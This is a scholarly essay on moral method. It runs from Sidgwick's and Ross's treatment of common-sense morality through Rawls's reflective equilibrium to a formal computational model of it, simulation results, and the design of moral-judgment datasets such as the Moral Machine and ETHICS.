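Sidgwick thought that the exceptions to ordinary moral rules tend to be cases where breaking the rule prevents harm. He argued that, on reflection, breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints expectations that the promiser chose to raise. The strength of the duty then seems to depend on how much harm the disappointment does, and people hesitate to insist on a promise if keeping it would do decidedly more harm than breaking it. Many of the lies that common sense tolerates also prevent harm. Utilitarianism would explain both why the rules usually hold, since reliable promises and honest speech generally make people happier, and why they sometimes give way. Skelton, in *Review of David Phillips, Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics*, quotes Sidgwick's description of utilitarianism as "a principle of synthesis" that joins the scattered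 and sometimes conflicting rules into one system. Skelton (2019) writes in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* that Sidgwick even believed common-sense morality to be unconsciously utilitarian.

Hurka objects that Sidgwick often moved from the fact that consequences matter in common-sense morality to the conclusion that nothing else does. For example, let *b* be the extra happiness that breaking a promise would produce, minus all the harm it would do. A utilitarian breaks the promise whenever *b* is greater than 0. Someone who also gives the promise itself a weight *w* breaks it only when *b* is greater than *w*. If *w* is 50, the two agree that the promise should be kept when *b* is −10 and broken when *b* is 500. They disagree only when *b* is between 0 and 50.

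Sidgwick's most persuasive exceptions, such as the poison and the sacrifice out of all proportion to its benefit, have a large *b*. They fit both rules, so they don't support utilitarianism over its rival. Hurka thinks common sense fits the rival better in cases where the gain is small. If someone has injured one person and can either compensate that person or give a stranger an equal benefit, utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer either. Common-sense morality favours compensation, even if the stranger would gain somewhat more. It also forbids lying to an invalid for a tiny overall gain. People's reluctance to push a man off a footbridge to save five others also fits the rival better, because it shows that saving a few more lives is not always enough to justify killing.

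### Whether the tests favour abstract principles

Abstract principles pass Sidgwick's tests more easily than concrete ones. Almost everyone can accept the axiom of justice, including most opponents of utilitarianism, because it leaves open which differences between people are relevant. The promise rule was tested against specific cases involving liars, dead relatives and poison. Hurka accuses Sidgwick of a double standard for applying the tests to ordinary rules but barely applying them to his own axioms.

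To show that people agree on the axioms, Sidgwick cited only two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant. He also claimed that a "plain man" would unhesitatingly think it wrong to pursue his own happiness if this sacrificed someone else's greater happiness. As Hurka remarks, Sidgwick had not surveyed anyone's opinions, and many people would probably find that principle too strict. Citing Kant is also a problem, because he accepted a duty of benevolence but did not think it justified lying or killing. Kant agrees with the principle if benevolence is one duty that others can outweigh, but that version does not lead to utilitarianism. He rejects the version that does, in which benevolence overrides everything else. The promise rule failed in the same way, because one version passed some of the tests and a different version passed the rest.

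Sidgwick also judged imprecision more harshly in common-sense morality than in utilitarianism. He criticised ordinary duties because nobody can weigh them exactly against each other. He admitted that nobody can compare pleasures exactly either, but treated this as a practical inconvenience. To choose between outcomes that seem to contain equal happiness, he added a principle of equality. In Skelton's illustration, three people could have 6 units of happiness each, or one could have 14 and the others 2 each. Both totals are 18, so Sidgwick's principle selects the equal distribution. Skelton comments in his review that a theory that needs such a supplement seems no better than the common-sense morality that Sidgwick criticised for needing one.

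The axioms also have difficulty with the consistency test. If prudence requires people to seek their own greatest good whatever happens to others, and benevolence requires them to seek everyone's, then a lie that harms others more than it benefits the liar is right according to prudence and wrong according to benevolence. Sidgwick discussed this conflict at the end of his book but could not resolve it.

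The tests are still reasonable to apply to anything people call self-evident. Hurka criticises Sidgwick but thinks one of his objections to ordinary duties is serious. If people simply see that promises bind, they should also be able to see where the obligation stops, and often they cannot.

The best defence of the axioms themselves is to read them more modestly. Benevolence would then be a duty that holds unless another duty outweighs it, and utilitarianism would follow because Sidgwick's long examination of common sense had left no other duty that could outweigh it. Kant could accept benevolence in this form. David Phillips, in the 2022 guide that Skelton reviews, also thinks Sidgwick is best read as reaching only this weaker duty, and that getting from it to utilitarianism requires further arguments.

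This makes Sidgwick's position more plausible, but his case for utilitarianism then depends on whether he eliminated every rival fairly. Hurka points out that he mentioned the duty not to harm others only briefly, although many philosophers consider it the core of the opposing view. The axiom of prudence also passed his examination, so benevolence was not the only duty left.

### Ross's several duties

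Ross avoided many of Sidgwick's difficulties by reinterpreting ordinary moral rules. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he called promise-keeping a prima facie duty, meaning a duty that holds unless a stronger one outweighs it. Gratitude, helping others and not harming them are also prima facie duties. Two such duties can conflict without contradicting each other. In the case of the burst pipes, Malory has a duty to take Chris shopping and a duty to help Sam. It would be inconsistent only to claim that Malory ought, all things considered, to do each. As Hurka observes, Sidgwick overlooked this possibility, since he thought that a conflict between rules proves that at least one needs an exception.

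The two approaches also differ about what follows from breaking the promise. If the promise rule contains an exception for emergencies, Malory owed Chris nothing once Sam phoned. On Ross's account the promise still counted, so Malory should feel some regret about breaking it and may owe Chris amends. Many people would probably agree with Ross, but researchers could not learn this from a survey that asked only whether Malory acted rightly.

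Ross and Sidgwick also disagreed about how people come to know moral principles. In *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, Hurka explains that Sidgwick most trusted reflection on abstract principles, while others in the same tradition trusted verdicts on particular cases. Ross took a position in between. He thought that people need a particular case to recognise a moral truth, but that the truth they recognise is already general. Someone who considers Malory's promise notices that keeping a promise tends to make an act right, and this is true of any promise. A judgment about a case therefore supports a principle about one feature of the case, even if another feature outweighs that one.

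Ross's theory is closer than Sidgwick's to what people ordinarily think. It keeps the familiar duties, allows that a small gain may not justify breaking a promise, and does not have to explain every exception by its effect on happiness. *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality* (2000) likewise finds common-sense morality more appealing when its principles identify considerations that count for or against an act without settling whether the act is right.

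The drawback is that the theory gives much less guidance. Ross offered no fixed ranking of the duties and no formula for weighing them. He held that harming someone is more serious than failing to help, but he didn't say how much more. He believed that there is always an exact truth about which duty is stronger, though people often cannot discover it. He called a right act a "fortunate act" because doing it is partly a matter of luck. Hurka does not find this objectionable, since some mathematical truths are also unknown and utilitarians cannot measure happiness precisely.

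That is a good reply to the charge that Ross's theory must be false, but the theory is still a weak systematisation. It leaves the weights of the duties open, so when duties conflict, almost any verdict is compatible with it. A utilitarian who cannot calculate the result at least knows which facts would settle the question. Anyone who wants to build software on Ross's duties has to get the weights from somewhere else.

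Ross was also vague about the boundaries of each duty. He replied to problem cases about promises by arguing that a promise can contain unstated conditions, as long as both parties would have accepted them. The man whose aunt's bank is failing could then move her money, because she would surely have agreed to that condition if he had mentioned it. But a critic can answer that she never agreed to it, and that what she would have accepted is not part of what he promised. The disagreements behind Sidgwick's seven conditions therefore remain, as disagreements about what a promise contains.

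### Whether Sidgwick was seeking reflective equilibrium

Scholars still disagree about the role of common-sense morality in Sidgwick's argument. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, sets out the two main positions. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), took Sidgwick to be seeking a form of reflective equilibrium. On this reading, Sidgwick's whole case for utilitarianism is that, after careful adjustment, it explains and fits common-sense morality better than its competitors. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that Sidgwick instead rested utilitarianism on self-evident propositions, which do not get their authority from agreement with ordinary judgments.

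Sidgwick's writing supports both readings. He took as his model Aristotle, who he thought had made the common-sense morality of Greece consistent by careful comparison and had presented it as what "we" think, not as something external. This fits Rawls's reading. But Sidgwick also wrote that he knew "by direct reflection" that benevolence was self-evident to him and the promise rule was not, which is closer to Singer's. The fourth test does not settle which reading is right. It makes disagreement a reason for doubt, but Sidgwick denied that a person who accepts a proposition only because others do has any real evidence for it.

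More recent work disagrees on the answer. *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality* makes a partial concession to Rawls by finding an element of justification by coherence in Sidgwick's argument from common sense to utilitarianism. Skelton's 2010 article goes further than Singer in the other direction and gives common-sense morality no role as evidence. Skelton's *Sidgwick's Ethics* (2025), a short introduction to the main disputes, includes Sidgwick's theory of moral knowledge and his argument against common-sense morality among its central subjects.

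The answer affects how far an accurate survey of ordinary moral judgments could have tested Sidgwick's utilitarianism. If Rawls is right, the survey would have been evidence for or against the theory, and the small-gain cases could have counted heavily against it. If Skelton is right, the survey could have shown that common sense was less utilitarian than Sidgwick believed, but this would not have undermined the foundation of his theory unless the survey also showed that competent judges rejected his axioms.

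## Reflective equilibrium, from Rawls to a computer model

The American philosopher John Rawls, whose reading of Sidgwick gives ordinary judgments so much authority, described his own way of testing principles against them in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*. He compared moral philosophy with inductive logic. Logicians look for rules that fit the inferences sensible people accept, and Rawls wanted rules that fit sensible people's verdicts on conflicts of interest. Sidgwick had let each reader choose whose judgments to rely on, but Rawls tried to settle in advance whose judgments count and which of their judgments to include.

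### Competent judges and considered judgments

A competent judge, in Rawls's sense, needs normal intelligence and an ordinary knowledge of the world, including the likely consequences of common actions. The judge must also be reasonable, which means looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to change their mind and allowing for their own prejudices. They must also be able to imagine what the conflicting interests mean to the people who have them. Rawls deliberately did not require the judge to hold any particular moral views. If he had defined competent judges as people who condemn lying, their agreement that lying is wrong would not have been evidence that it is.

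Competent people still judge badly when they are frightened, rushed or bribed, so Rawls used only their considered judgments. The judge must not stand to gain or suffer from the verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts and heard everyone concerned, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must also tend to agree about similar cases. The verdict must also be intuitive, which for Rawls meant only that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying a principle. Otherwise a utilitarian could add up the happiness, report the result as a judgment and then cite it as evidence for utilitarianism. Rawls also excluded judgments about hypothetical cases, which would rule out all ratings of trolley problems.

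These conditions are less neutral than they look. The rule against personal interest excludes slaves' judgments about whether slavery is wrong, because they have a stake in the answer, even though they know the most about slavery.

A set of principles explicates the considered judgments if a competent person applying the principles consistently, without consulting intuition, would reach the judges' verdict in every case. In model-fitting terms, explication means that every residual is zero. The judges need not have the principles in mind, and the principles need not describe how anyone thinks. Rawls did not think explication was enough to justify the principles. He also asked whether competent judges would accept them after open discussion, whether they settled hard cases, and whether judges would still find them reasonable when they conflicted with a considered judgment, and so be inclined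 to give up the judgment. That last test is hard to reconcile with explication, which adjusts only the principles to fit the judgments.

### Adjusting in both directions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls made revising judgments a regular part of the method. He now defined considered judgments simply as those people make with confidence, when they are not upset and have nothing to gain. If one of these judgments conflicts with a principle, a person may change either, and a new case or argument can always disturb the reflective equilibrium they reach. Rawls also dropped the panel of competent judges, and wrote that for the purposes of his book only the views of the author and the reader counted.

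A well-known example from Peter Singer shows how a principle can lead someone to change a judgment. Most people think it wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save a pair of shoes, but see nothing wrong in buying shoes when the same money could save a child abroad. The principle "prevent a death if it costs you no more than a pair of shoes" fits only the first judgment. A person can add an exception for distant children and then ask whether distance matters, or can keep the principle and change their judgment about buying shoes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, philosophers who defend principles with arguments and examples are probably using this method, including those who "bite the bullet" and change a judgment to save an appealing principle.

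Rawls treated some judgments as more open to revision than others. He was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and thought any acceptable theory of justice had to fit those judgments. He was much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and expected the principles to guide him there. Rawls later stressed that people also have considered judgments about general principles, so the method involves more than comparing general statements with particular verdicts.

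How far a person's views change depends on which alternatives they consider. In a narrow equilibrium, someone tidies up their existing judgments using the principles that fit them best. In a wide equilibrium, they also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. Norman Daniels, in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), described the wide version as a fit between considered judgments, principles and background theories, which might concern what a person is, what morality is for, or how societies work. Daniels required the background theories to have some support besides the judgments that the principles systematise, since otherwise they would add no new evidence. He hoped these theories would make moral disagreements more tractable, because people who cannot agree about a principle may be able to make progress on the theory of society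 behind it. Whoever carries out the method must also choose which theories to admit.

### A model that a computer can run

"Fit" and "equilibrium" remained metaphors for decades, and critics doubted that anyone could make them precise. In response, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presented a model of narrow reflective equilibrium. The model uses a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, together with their negations. A person's commitments, *C*, are the sentences in the pool that they accept. These may conflict indirectly, but can't include both a sentence and its negation. A theory, *T*, is a consistent set of principles chosen from the same pool. Its content is those principles and everything that follows from them, according to a fixed list of valid arguments.

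The model gives every combination of commitments and theory a score:

*Z* = *w*₁ × account + *w*₂ × systematicity + *w*₃ × faithfulness

The three weights add up to one. Account measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments, systematicity how much the theory implies with how few principles, and faithfulness how many of the initial commitments survive. If the pool contains *N* sentences, not counting negations, the measures are:

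account = 1 − (*d* / *N*)²

systematicity = 1 − ((*p* − 1) / *m*)²

faithfulness = 1 − (*k* / *N*)²

The distance *d* increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on. The theory has *p* principles and its content has *m* sentences, while *k* is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments does not reduce faithfulness. Shortfalls are squared, so small ones lower the scores only slightly and larger ones lower them disproportionately more. With seven sentences, losing one initial commitment lowers faithfulness by 0.020 and losing a second lowers it by a further 0.061. A theory with a single principle always has a systematicity of 1, however little it implies, and an empty theory has a systematicity of 0.

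The program alternates between two steps. It first holds the commitments fixed and searches all consistent theories for the one with the highest score. Then it holds that theory fixed and searches all permitted sets of commitments in the same way. When options tie, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. It stops when neither step changes anything, which always eventually happens because each change raises the score and there are finitely many combinations.

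Beisbart and colleagues call a combination a global optimum if no other has a higher score. A full equilibrium is a global optimum in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

### A case with two solutions

Case C, one of the paper's examples, has seven sentences without content. The table gives them invented content, using the trolley and the surgeon. A dash means the person or principle takes no position.

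| Sentence | Invented content | At the start | According to s₁ | According to s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Any act that saves more lives than it costs is right | – | accept | reject |
| s₂ | Killing someone as a means is always wrong, but killing someone as a side-effect of saving more people is right | – | reject | accept |
| s₃ | It is right to tell a lie that saves five people | accept | accept | – |
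| s₄ | It is right to push the man off the footbridge to save five | accept | accept | reject |
| s₅ | It is right to divert the trolley from five people to one | accept | accept | accept |
| s₆ | It is wrong for a surgeon to kill one person for organs that would save five | accept | reject | accept |
| s₇ | It is wrong for a surgeon to kill one person for organs that would save one | accept | – | accept |

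The starting verdicts are consistent, but neither principle fits them all. Each agrees with three, contradicts one and is silent about another.

The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. A theory that lists the five starting verdicts as principles matches them almost perfectly, but its systematicity is only 0.67 and its total score is 0.818. A theory with s₂ as its only principle scores 0.952. Adding s₃ raises the score to 0.970, the highest available at this stage. The pair s₁ and s₇ has the same score, so the program chooses between the two pairs at random. In the run the paper describes, it chose s₂ and s₃.

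| Step | Principles | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: theory | s₂, s₃ | s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2: commitments | s₂, s₃ | not s₁, s₂, s₃, not s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3: theory | s₂ | not s₁, s₂, s₃, not s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4: commitments | s₂ | not s₁, s₂, not s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

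At step 2, the person adopts everything the theory implies and so comes to oppose pushing the man. At step 3, s₃ is removed from the theory, because having one fewer principle is worth more than implying one more commitment. The theory then no longer implies the verdict on the lie, and the person drops that verdict at step 4, which improves the score by only about 0.001. Two more steps change nothing, and the result is a full equilibrium.

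The person no longer has any view about whether the lie is wrong, because the remaining principle concerns killing and implies nothing about lies. It would be strange to give up a confident judgment for that reason, especially as nothing in the theory conflicts with it.

If the program chooses s₁ and s₇ at step 1, the corresponding steps lead to s₁ alone, with the same final score. The person then approves of the surgeon who kills one to save five and has no view about killing one to save one. With the invented content, the random choice at step 1 therefore decides whether the surgeon may kill. Beisbart and colleagues expected two solutions here because the starting commitments give no reason to prefer either principle.

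The model does better on less symmetrical cases. In another of their examples, case B, the person starts with s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, which are inconsistent because s₂ forbids the push that s₄ approves. The process removes the contradiction by replacing s₂ with s₁. This is sensible because s₁ implies the other three commitments, and it shows that the model can give up a general principle to keep verdicts on cases.

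### How often the process reaches an equilibrium

Each step changes either the theory or the commitments, so the process can stop when only changing both at once would improve the score. This happens in case C if the weights for account and systematicity are 0.55 and 0.35. The person keeps s₂ and s₃ as principles and stops at a score of 0.991. Keeping only s₂, with no view about the lie, would score 0.992, but that requires changing the theory and the commitments at once.

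To find out how common this is, Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments, using the same seven sentences and the original weights. The process ended at a global optimum in 95 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of those optima were full equilibria (about 71 per cent of all runs). The researchers also ran 500 simulations with the starting commitments from their four examples and random weights. Of these, 88 per cent ended at a global optimum, and 65 per cent of those optima were full equilibria (about 57 per cent of all runs).

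Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model on much more varied material. They randomly generated 200 sets of inferences for pools of six to nine sentences and their negations, and combined them with random starting commitments and 36 sets of weights (*Introduction*). They compared the original model with three variants, for 576,000 combinations in all. The original still ended at a global optimum about three-quarters of the time. However, only about 9 per cent of its end states were full equilibria, and the share fell as the pool grew (chapter *Full RE States*).

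Varying the weights cannot fully explain the drop from 57 to 9 per cent, because the earlier simulations varied them too. The original seven-sentence pool, in which two principles imply most of the other sentences, was probably unusually favourable. Freivogel and Cacean do not think a low share is necessarily a failure, since people can come to understand a topic better without reaching a full equilibrium. But it is a weak result for anyone who thinks only a full equilibrium justifies a moral view.

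Larger pools also make the search impractical. One published reconstruction of an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson on the trolley problem contains 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion sets of commitments. Two of Freivogel and Cacean's variants avoid searching them all by changing only one sentence at each step, which is also closer to how people think. According to the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, only about a third to a half of the end states of these variants were global optima, and the share fell as the pool grew. Freivogel and Cacean found no variant that was best overall. They say in the report's *Summary* that performance depends crucially on the weights, the pool, the inferences and the starting commitments, and that their results give no solid basis for predicting performance with much larger pools.

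### The modeller's decisions

All four inputs are set before the process begins, and the modeller supplies all of them except the starting commitments. Small changes to case C show how much these inputs matter.

The process can choose only principles that are already in the pool. Suppose the modeller adds an eighth sentence, "any act that saves more lives than it takes is right, except killing someone for their organs, which is always wrong". This implies all five starting verdicts, so the person adopts it as the only principle, gives up none of the verdicts and reaches a perfect score of 1. The tie disappears, and so does any pressure to reconsider the push or the lie. The new principle looks tailored to the verdicts, but the model counts principles without considering how complicated each one is. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest leaving complicated principles and artificial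 predicates such as "grue" out of the pool. The modeller then has to decide in advance which principles are too contrived to consider, and rival moral theorists are likely to disagree about that.

The inferences can be just as controversial. The principle s₂ forbids the push only if the agent kills the man as a means, and Greene and colleagues noted that the agent does not strictly need him to die. A modeller who accepts this point will say that s₂ implies nothing about the push. Because s₂ then covers fewer cases, the pair s₂ and s₃ scores 0.966 at step 1, while s₁ and s₇ still score 0.970. This breaks the tie, so the process always ends with s₁, which allows the surgeon to kill one person to save five. The person's starting verdicts are the same, so the change comes only from a doubt about how to describe the footbridge case.

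The weights determine which judgments survive. With the original weights, the person loses the verdict on the lie, but with 0.55 for account and 0.35 for systematicity, they keep it as a second principle. The squares in the formulas also affect the result, and Freivogel and Cacean remark that the original paper gives no reason for them. In the measures they tested without squares, the commitments at a global optimum match the theory perfectly whenever account has more weight than faithfulness, and every initial commitment survives if faithfulness has more weight. A small change in the weights can therefore switch the model from revising judgments freely to keeping them all.

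Beisbart and colleagues consider it a strength that their model makes such choices explicit, since people who use the method informally also have to balance these aims but rarely say how. They suggest several ways of setting the weights. One is to look for weights that give the results defenders of reflective equilibrium expect. That might show what they have in mind, but the simulations could then hardly count as independent support for the method. Another is to let the weights vary with the topic, or to leave them to the person using the method, which would make its guidance less specific and possibly arbitrary. A modeller can at least report the results for a range of weights, as Beisbart and colleagues did when they checked that their four examples came out the same for nearby values.

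### Is the method too conservative?

Richard Brandt complained in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that reflective equilibrium may only reshuffle people's moral prejudices without making them more credible. Singer had raised a similar worry in 1974. He thought many moral judgments are left over from abandoned religious systems or from customs that suited the distant past, so a sound moral theory might have to reject a great many of them.

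One partial reply to Singer is Daniels's wide equilibrium, in which a historical or psychological explanation of a judgment can be a background theory. A person who learns that a conviction comes from an abandoned taboo then has a reason to give it up. But the person still has to decide which origins discredit a judgment, and that will often depend on other moral judgments.

Beisbart and colleagues reply that the amount of conservatism depends on the weights, because giving faithfulness less weight makes it easier to abandon initial commitments. Baumberger and Brun likewise describe an equilibrium as a balance between a "conservative" pull from the initial commitments and a "progressive" pull from aims such as systematicity. Freivogel (2024), in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?*, tests the objection with simulations that compare the model with deliberately conservative procedures.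 The results favour the model only for certain weights, generally those that emphasise account and systematicity.

Reducing the weight of faithfulness does not fully answer Brandt's objection, however. The model applies the same penalty for losing a prejudice as for losing a careful judgment, because all commitments count equally. Beisbart and colleagues say that it would be easy to give commitments different weights, but someone would have to choose those weights too. Systematicity does not separate prejudice from insight either, since "Foreigners' interests do not matter" is a single principle with a great many implications and would score very well.

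The modeller also cannot remove the conservative element altogether. Freivogel and Cacean point out that if faithfulness has no weight, every theory with one principle becomes a global optimum once the person accepts exactly what it implies. The principle that promises are sacred and the principle that they are worthless would then both score 1. In this model, only the initial commitments give a reason to prefer one to the other.

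### Is it too permissive?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that the method is too weak to justify moral beliefs. They were willing to assume that each person would reach a single equilibrium, but thought that people with different starting points would reach different ones. In one of their examples, someone begins with the firm conviction that people ought occasionally to kill at random. Such a person could adjust their principles and judgments without making a mistake and still end up with a coherent but appalling morality.

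Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the formal model to test how far apart people end up. He generated 13,000 sets of inferences at random and ran the process from two random starting points for each. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these, about 27 per cent, the two equilibria were the same. The share of the pairs that were at least compatible, meaning that one person could combine both sets of commitments without contradiction, rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end.

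Part of that increase is weak evidence of agreement between people. Many pairs were incompatible at the start because one of the two random sets was itself inconsistent. Full equilibria are always consistent, so some pairs may have become compatible mainly because each person had removed their own contradictions. The average similarity within pairs, which avoids this problem, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

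Freivogel also tested the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify any position. For each of 30 sets of inferences, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. Typically about 870 led to a full equilibrium, with only about 22 different sets of commitments among them. The method therefore eliminates most positions. But for every sentence in all 30 sets, some equilibrium included the sentence and another included its negation. So if the topic were killing at random, someone could reach an equilibrium that approved of it.

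Freivogel thinks this is tolerable. He regards reflective equilibrium as a pluralist method that can justify more than one view, and points out that people have a reason to reconsider their views when they discover that others have reached a different equilibrium. The simulated people never learn about each other, so the model leaves out both this source of agreement and the possibility that contact would make people hold their views more firmly.

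The amount of convergence depends heavily on the weights. Freivogel chose 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness after searching for values that produced many full equilibria. With Beisbart and colleagues' original weights, 34 per cent of pairs reached the same equilibrium, and the typical number of different end states was 16. With only 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness, 15 per cent of pairs did, and the typical number of end states was 55. Freivogel suggests that systematicity promotes agreement because it restricts the theories people can choose. The effect is real, but it comes from an inductive bias that all the simulated people share. If they agree because the modeller gave them the same strong preference for theories with few principles, their agreement is poor evidence that the judgments support those principles.

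*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports a less encouraging result from a different kind of model, in which simulated people consider cases one at a time instead of all at once. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, a person may ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or relax how closely cases have to match the principle. Each person is certain to reach an equilibrium, but a group rarely settles on a small number of them. Even people who start from the same point can diverge, because they resolve conflicts in different ways. Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made assumptions that favour success, so they expect real people who reflect alone to do no better. They suspect that when communities do agree, discussion has helped them.

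Even complete convergence would not answer Kelly and McGrath's example, since a whole community could start out in favour of random killing. One could restrict which judgments a person may start from, but requiring calm, confidence and factual knowledge would not exclude a fanatic, who may have all three. Rawls's 1951 condition that other competent judges tend to agree would exclude a lone fanatic's judgments, but it would also have excluded those of the first people to condemn child labour.

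## Choosing the cases, the raters and the answers allowed

A person using reflective equilibrium starts with their own judgments, and the equilibrium they reach depends on them. A learned model depends in much the same way on its dataset, but the dataset's designers decide which cases people see, which answers they can give and whose answers count. Any of these decisions can favour one moral theory over another before anyone fits a model.

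### The contrasts in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, asked visitors what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing one of two groups. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories.

Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty kinds of character that included girls, old men, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The program generated one entirely at random and two for each of six contrasts: men versus women, young versus old, fit versus unfit, high versus low social status, humans versus pets, and larger versus smaller groups. It also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether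 the pedestrians were crossing legally.

For each of the nine factors, the researchers subtracted the probability that visitors spared one side from the probability that they spared the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues suggest these three as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics.

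Nobody in these scenes was related to the visitor or had made a promise, and every death was certain. A model fitted to the choices therefore cannot learn a principle about promises, duties to one's own family or small risks of death, however strongly people feel about them. Visitors mostly had to compare victims, which suits theories that rank outcomes, and most of Ross's duties did not apply. The main exception was the choice between swerving and staying on course, which let visitors treat killing as worse than letting die, but they only weakly preferred staying on course.

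Leaving a feature out can also prevent an ugly result. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) imagine a version of the website that forces people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars. The actual website never mentioned race, so its data cannot support a principle about race. Few people would object to leaving race out, but the designers made that moral decision for the visitors.

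### When people may decline to choose

The Moral Machine did not let visitors answer that a difference between people should not matter. To test whether this affected the results, Bigman and Gray randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups and asked how makers should program driverless cars. One group had to choose which kind of person the car should save. The other could also answer that the car should treat both kinds equally. In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. In the second, 97.9 per cent chose to treat men and women equally, and about 80 per cent chose to treat children and elderly people equally.

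Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy less attractively. Bigman and Gray had already surveyed 843 Americans using a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, the new wording lowered support for equality by 16 percentage points or more, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender. By contrast, 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law.

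The reply also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age if they thought it irrelevant, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. This holds only if nearly everyone ignored age. A difference of 0.49 means that visitors spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time. That would happen if 49 per cent always spared the young and the other 51 per cent ignored age, sparing each side half the time. It would also happen if about three-quarters always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. The same average can therefore come from a population in which most people think age irrelevant or from one in which nobody does.

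Better evidence comes from sliders that the website offered after a session. Visitors could set the importance of each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most people favoured the young. The sliders started from an estimate based on each visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Still, "ignore gender" is the most popular answer in both formats that allow it, so the preference for women in the forced choices is a poor basis for a principle. The evidence about age conflicts, perhaps partly because Bigman and Gray asked about a general policy while the Moral Machine asked about particular accidents, and people's principles need not match their verdicts.

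Another way to decline to choose is to flip a coin. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient, and 62 others could leave the decision to a coin. Of the second group's 930 answers, 275 left it to the coin, 581 chose the more popular patient and 74 chose the less popular one.

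A modeller who wants a single ranking has to decide what to do with the 275 coin flips. Dropping them gives the popular patients 88.7 per cent of the votes, while counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives the popular patients 77.3 per cent. People who had to choose gave them 83.4 per cent, and the researchers found that neither method reproduced this result. In a close contest, the choice of method could change the winner.

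The implications of a coin flip for a principle depend on why people flip. McElfresh and colleagues turned several possible reasons into formulas. In one, people flip when the patients seem almost equally deserving. The score for choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is the difference between their overall values, the score for flipping is a constant λ, and the probability of each answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score. In another, people flip when each patient is better in some respect. The score for choosing *i* is then *i*'s advantage on whichever feature is least favourable to *i*.

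Suppose, with invented numbers, that *i* is ahead by 5 points for age and behind by 1 for drinking, and that λ is 1. If overall value is the sum of the two, the first formula gives *i* a score of 4 and predicts that 95 per cent of people will choose *i*. The second gives *i* a score of −1 and predicts that 88 per cent will flip. Making *i* younger would not change the second prediction. A modeller could therefore find out which formula is more accurate by improving one patient slightly and asking again. If people stop flipping, they probably thought the two claims nearly equal. If they keep flipping, they may think that youth cannot make up for drinking, or they may not want to play god. A principle that treats both patients as equally deserving would be accurate only for the people who stopped.

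### Moral theories as categories

In the Moral Machine, the theory is implicit in the choice of features, but some designers use moral theories openly. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples built to test what language models know about ordinary morality. It covers justice, virtue ethics, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Paid online workers wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers checked the labels. The researchers thought relying on one theory would be arbitrary, and that established theories contain wisdom computer scientists should not try to reinvent. They also cited Sidgwick for the claim that common-sense morality can be unclear and inconsistent.

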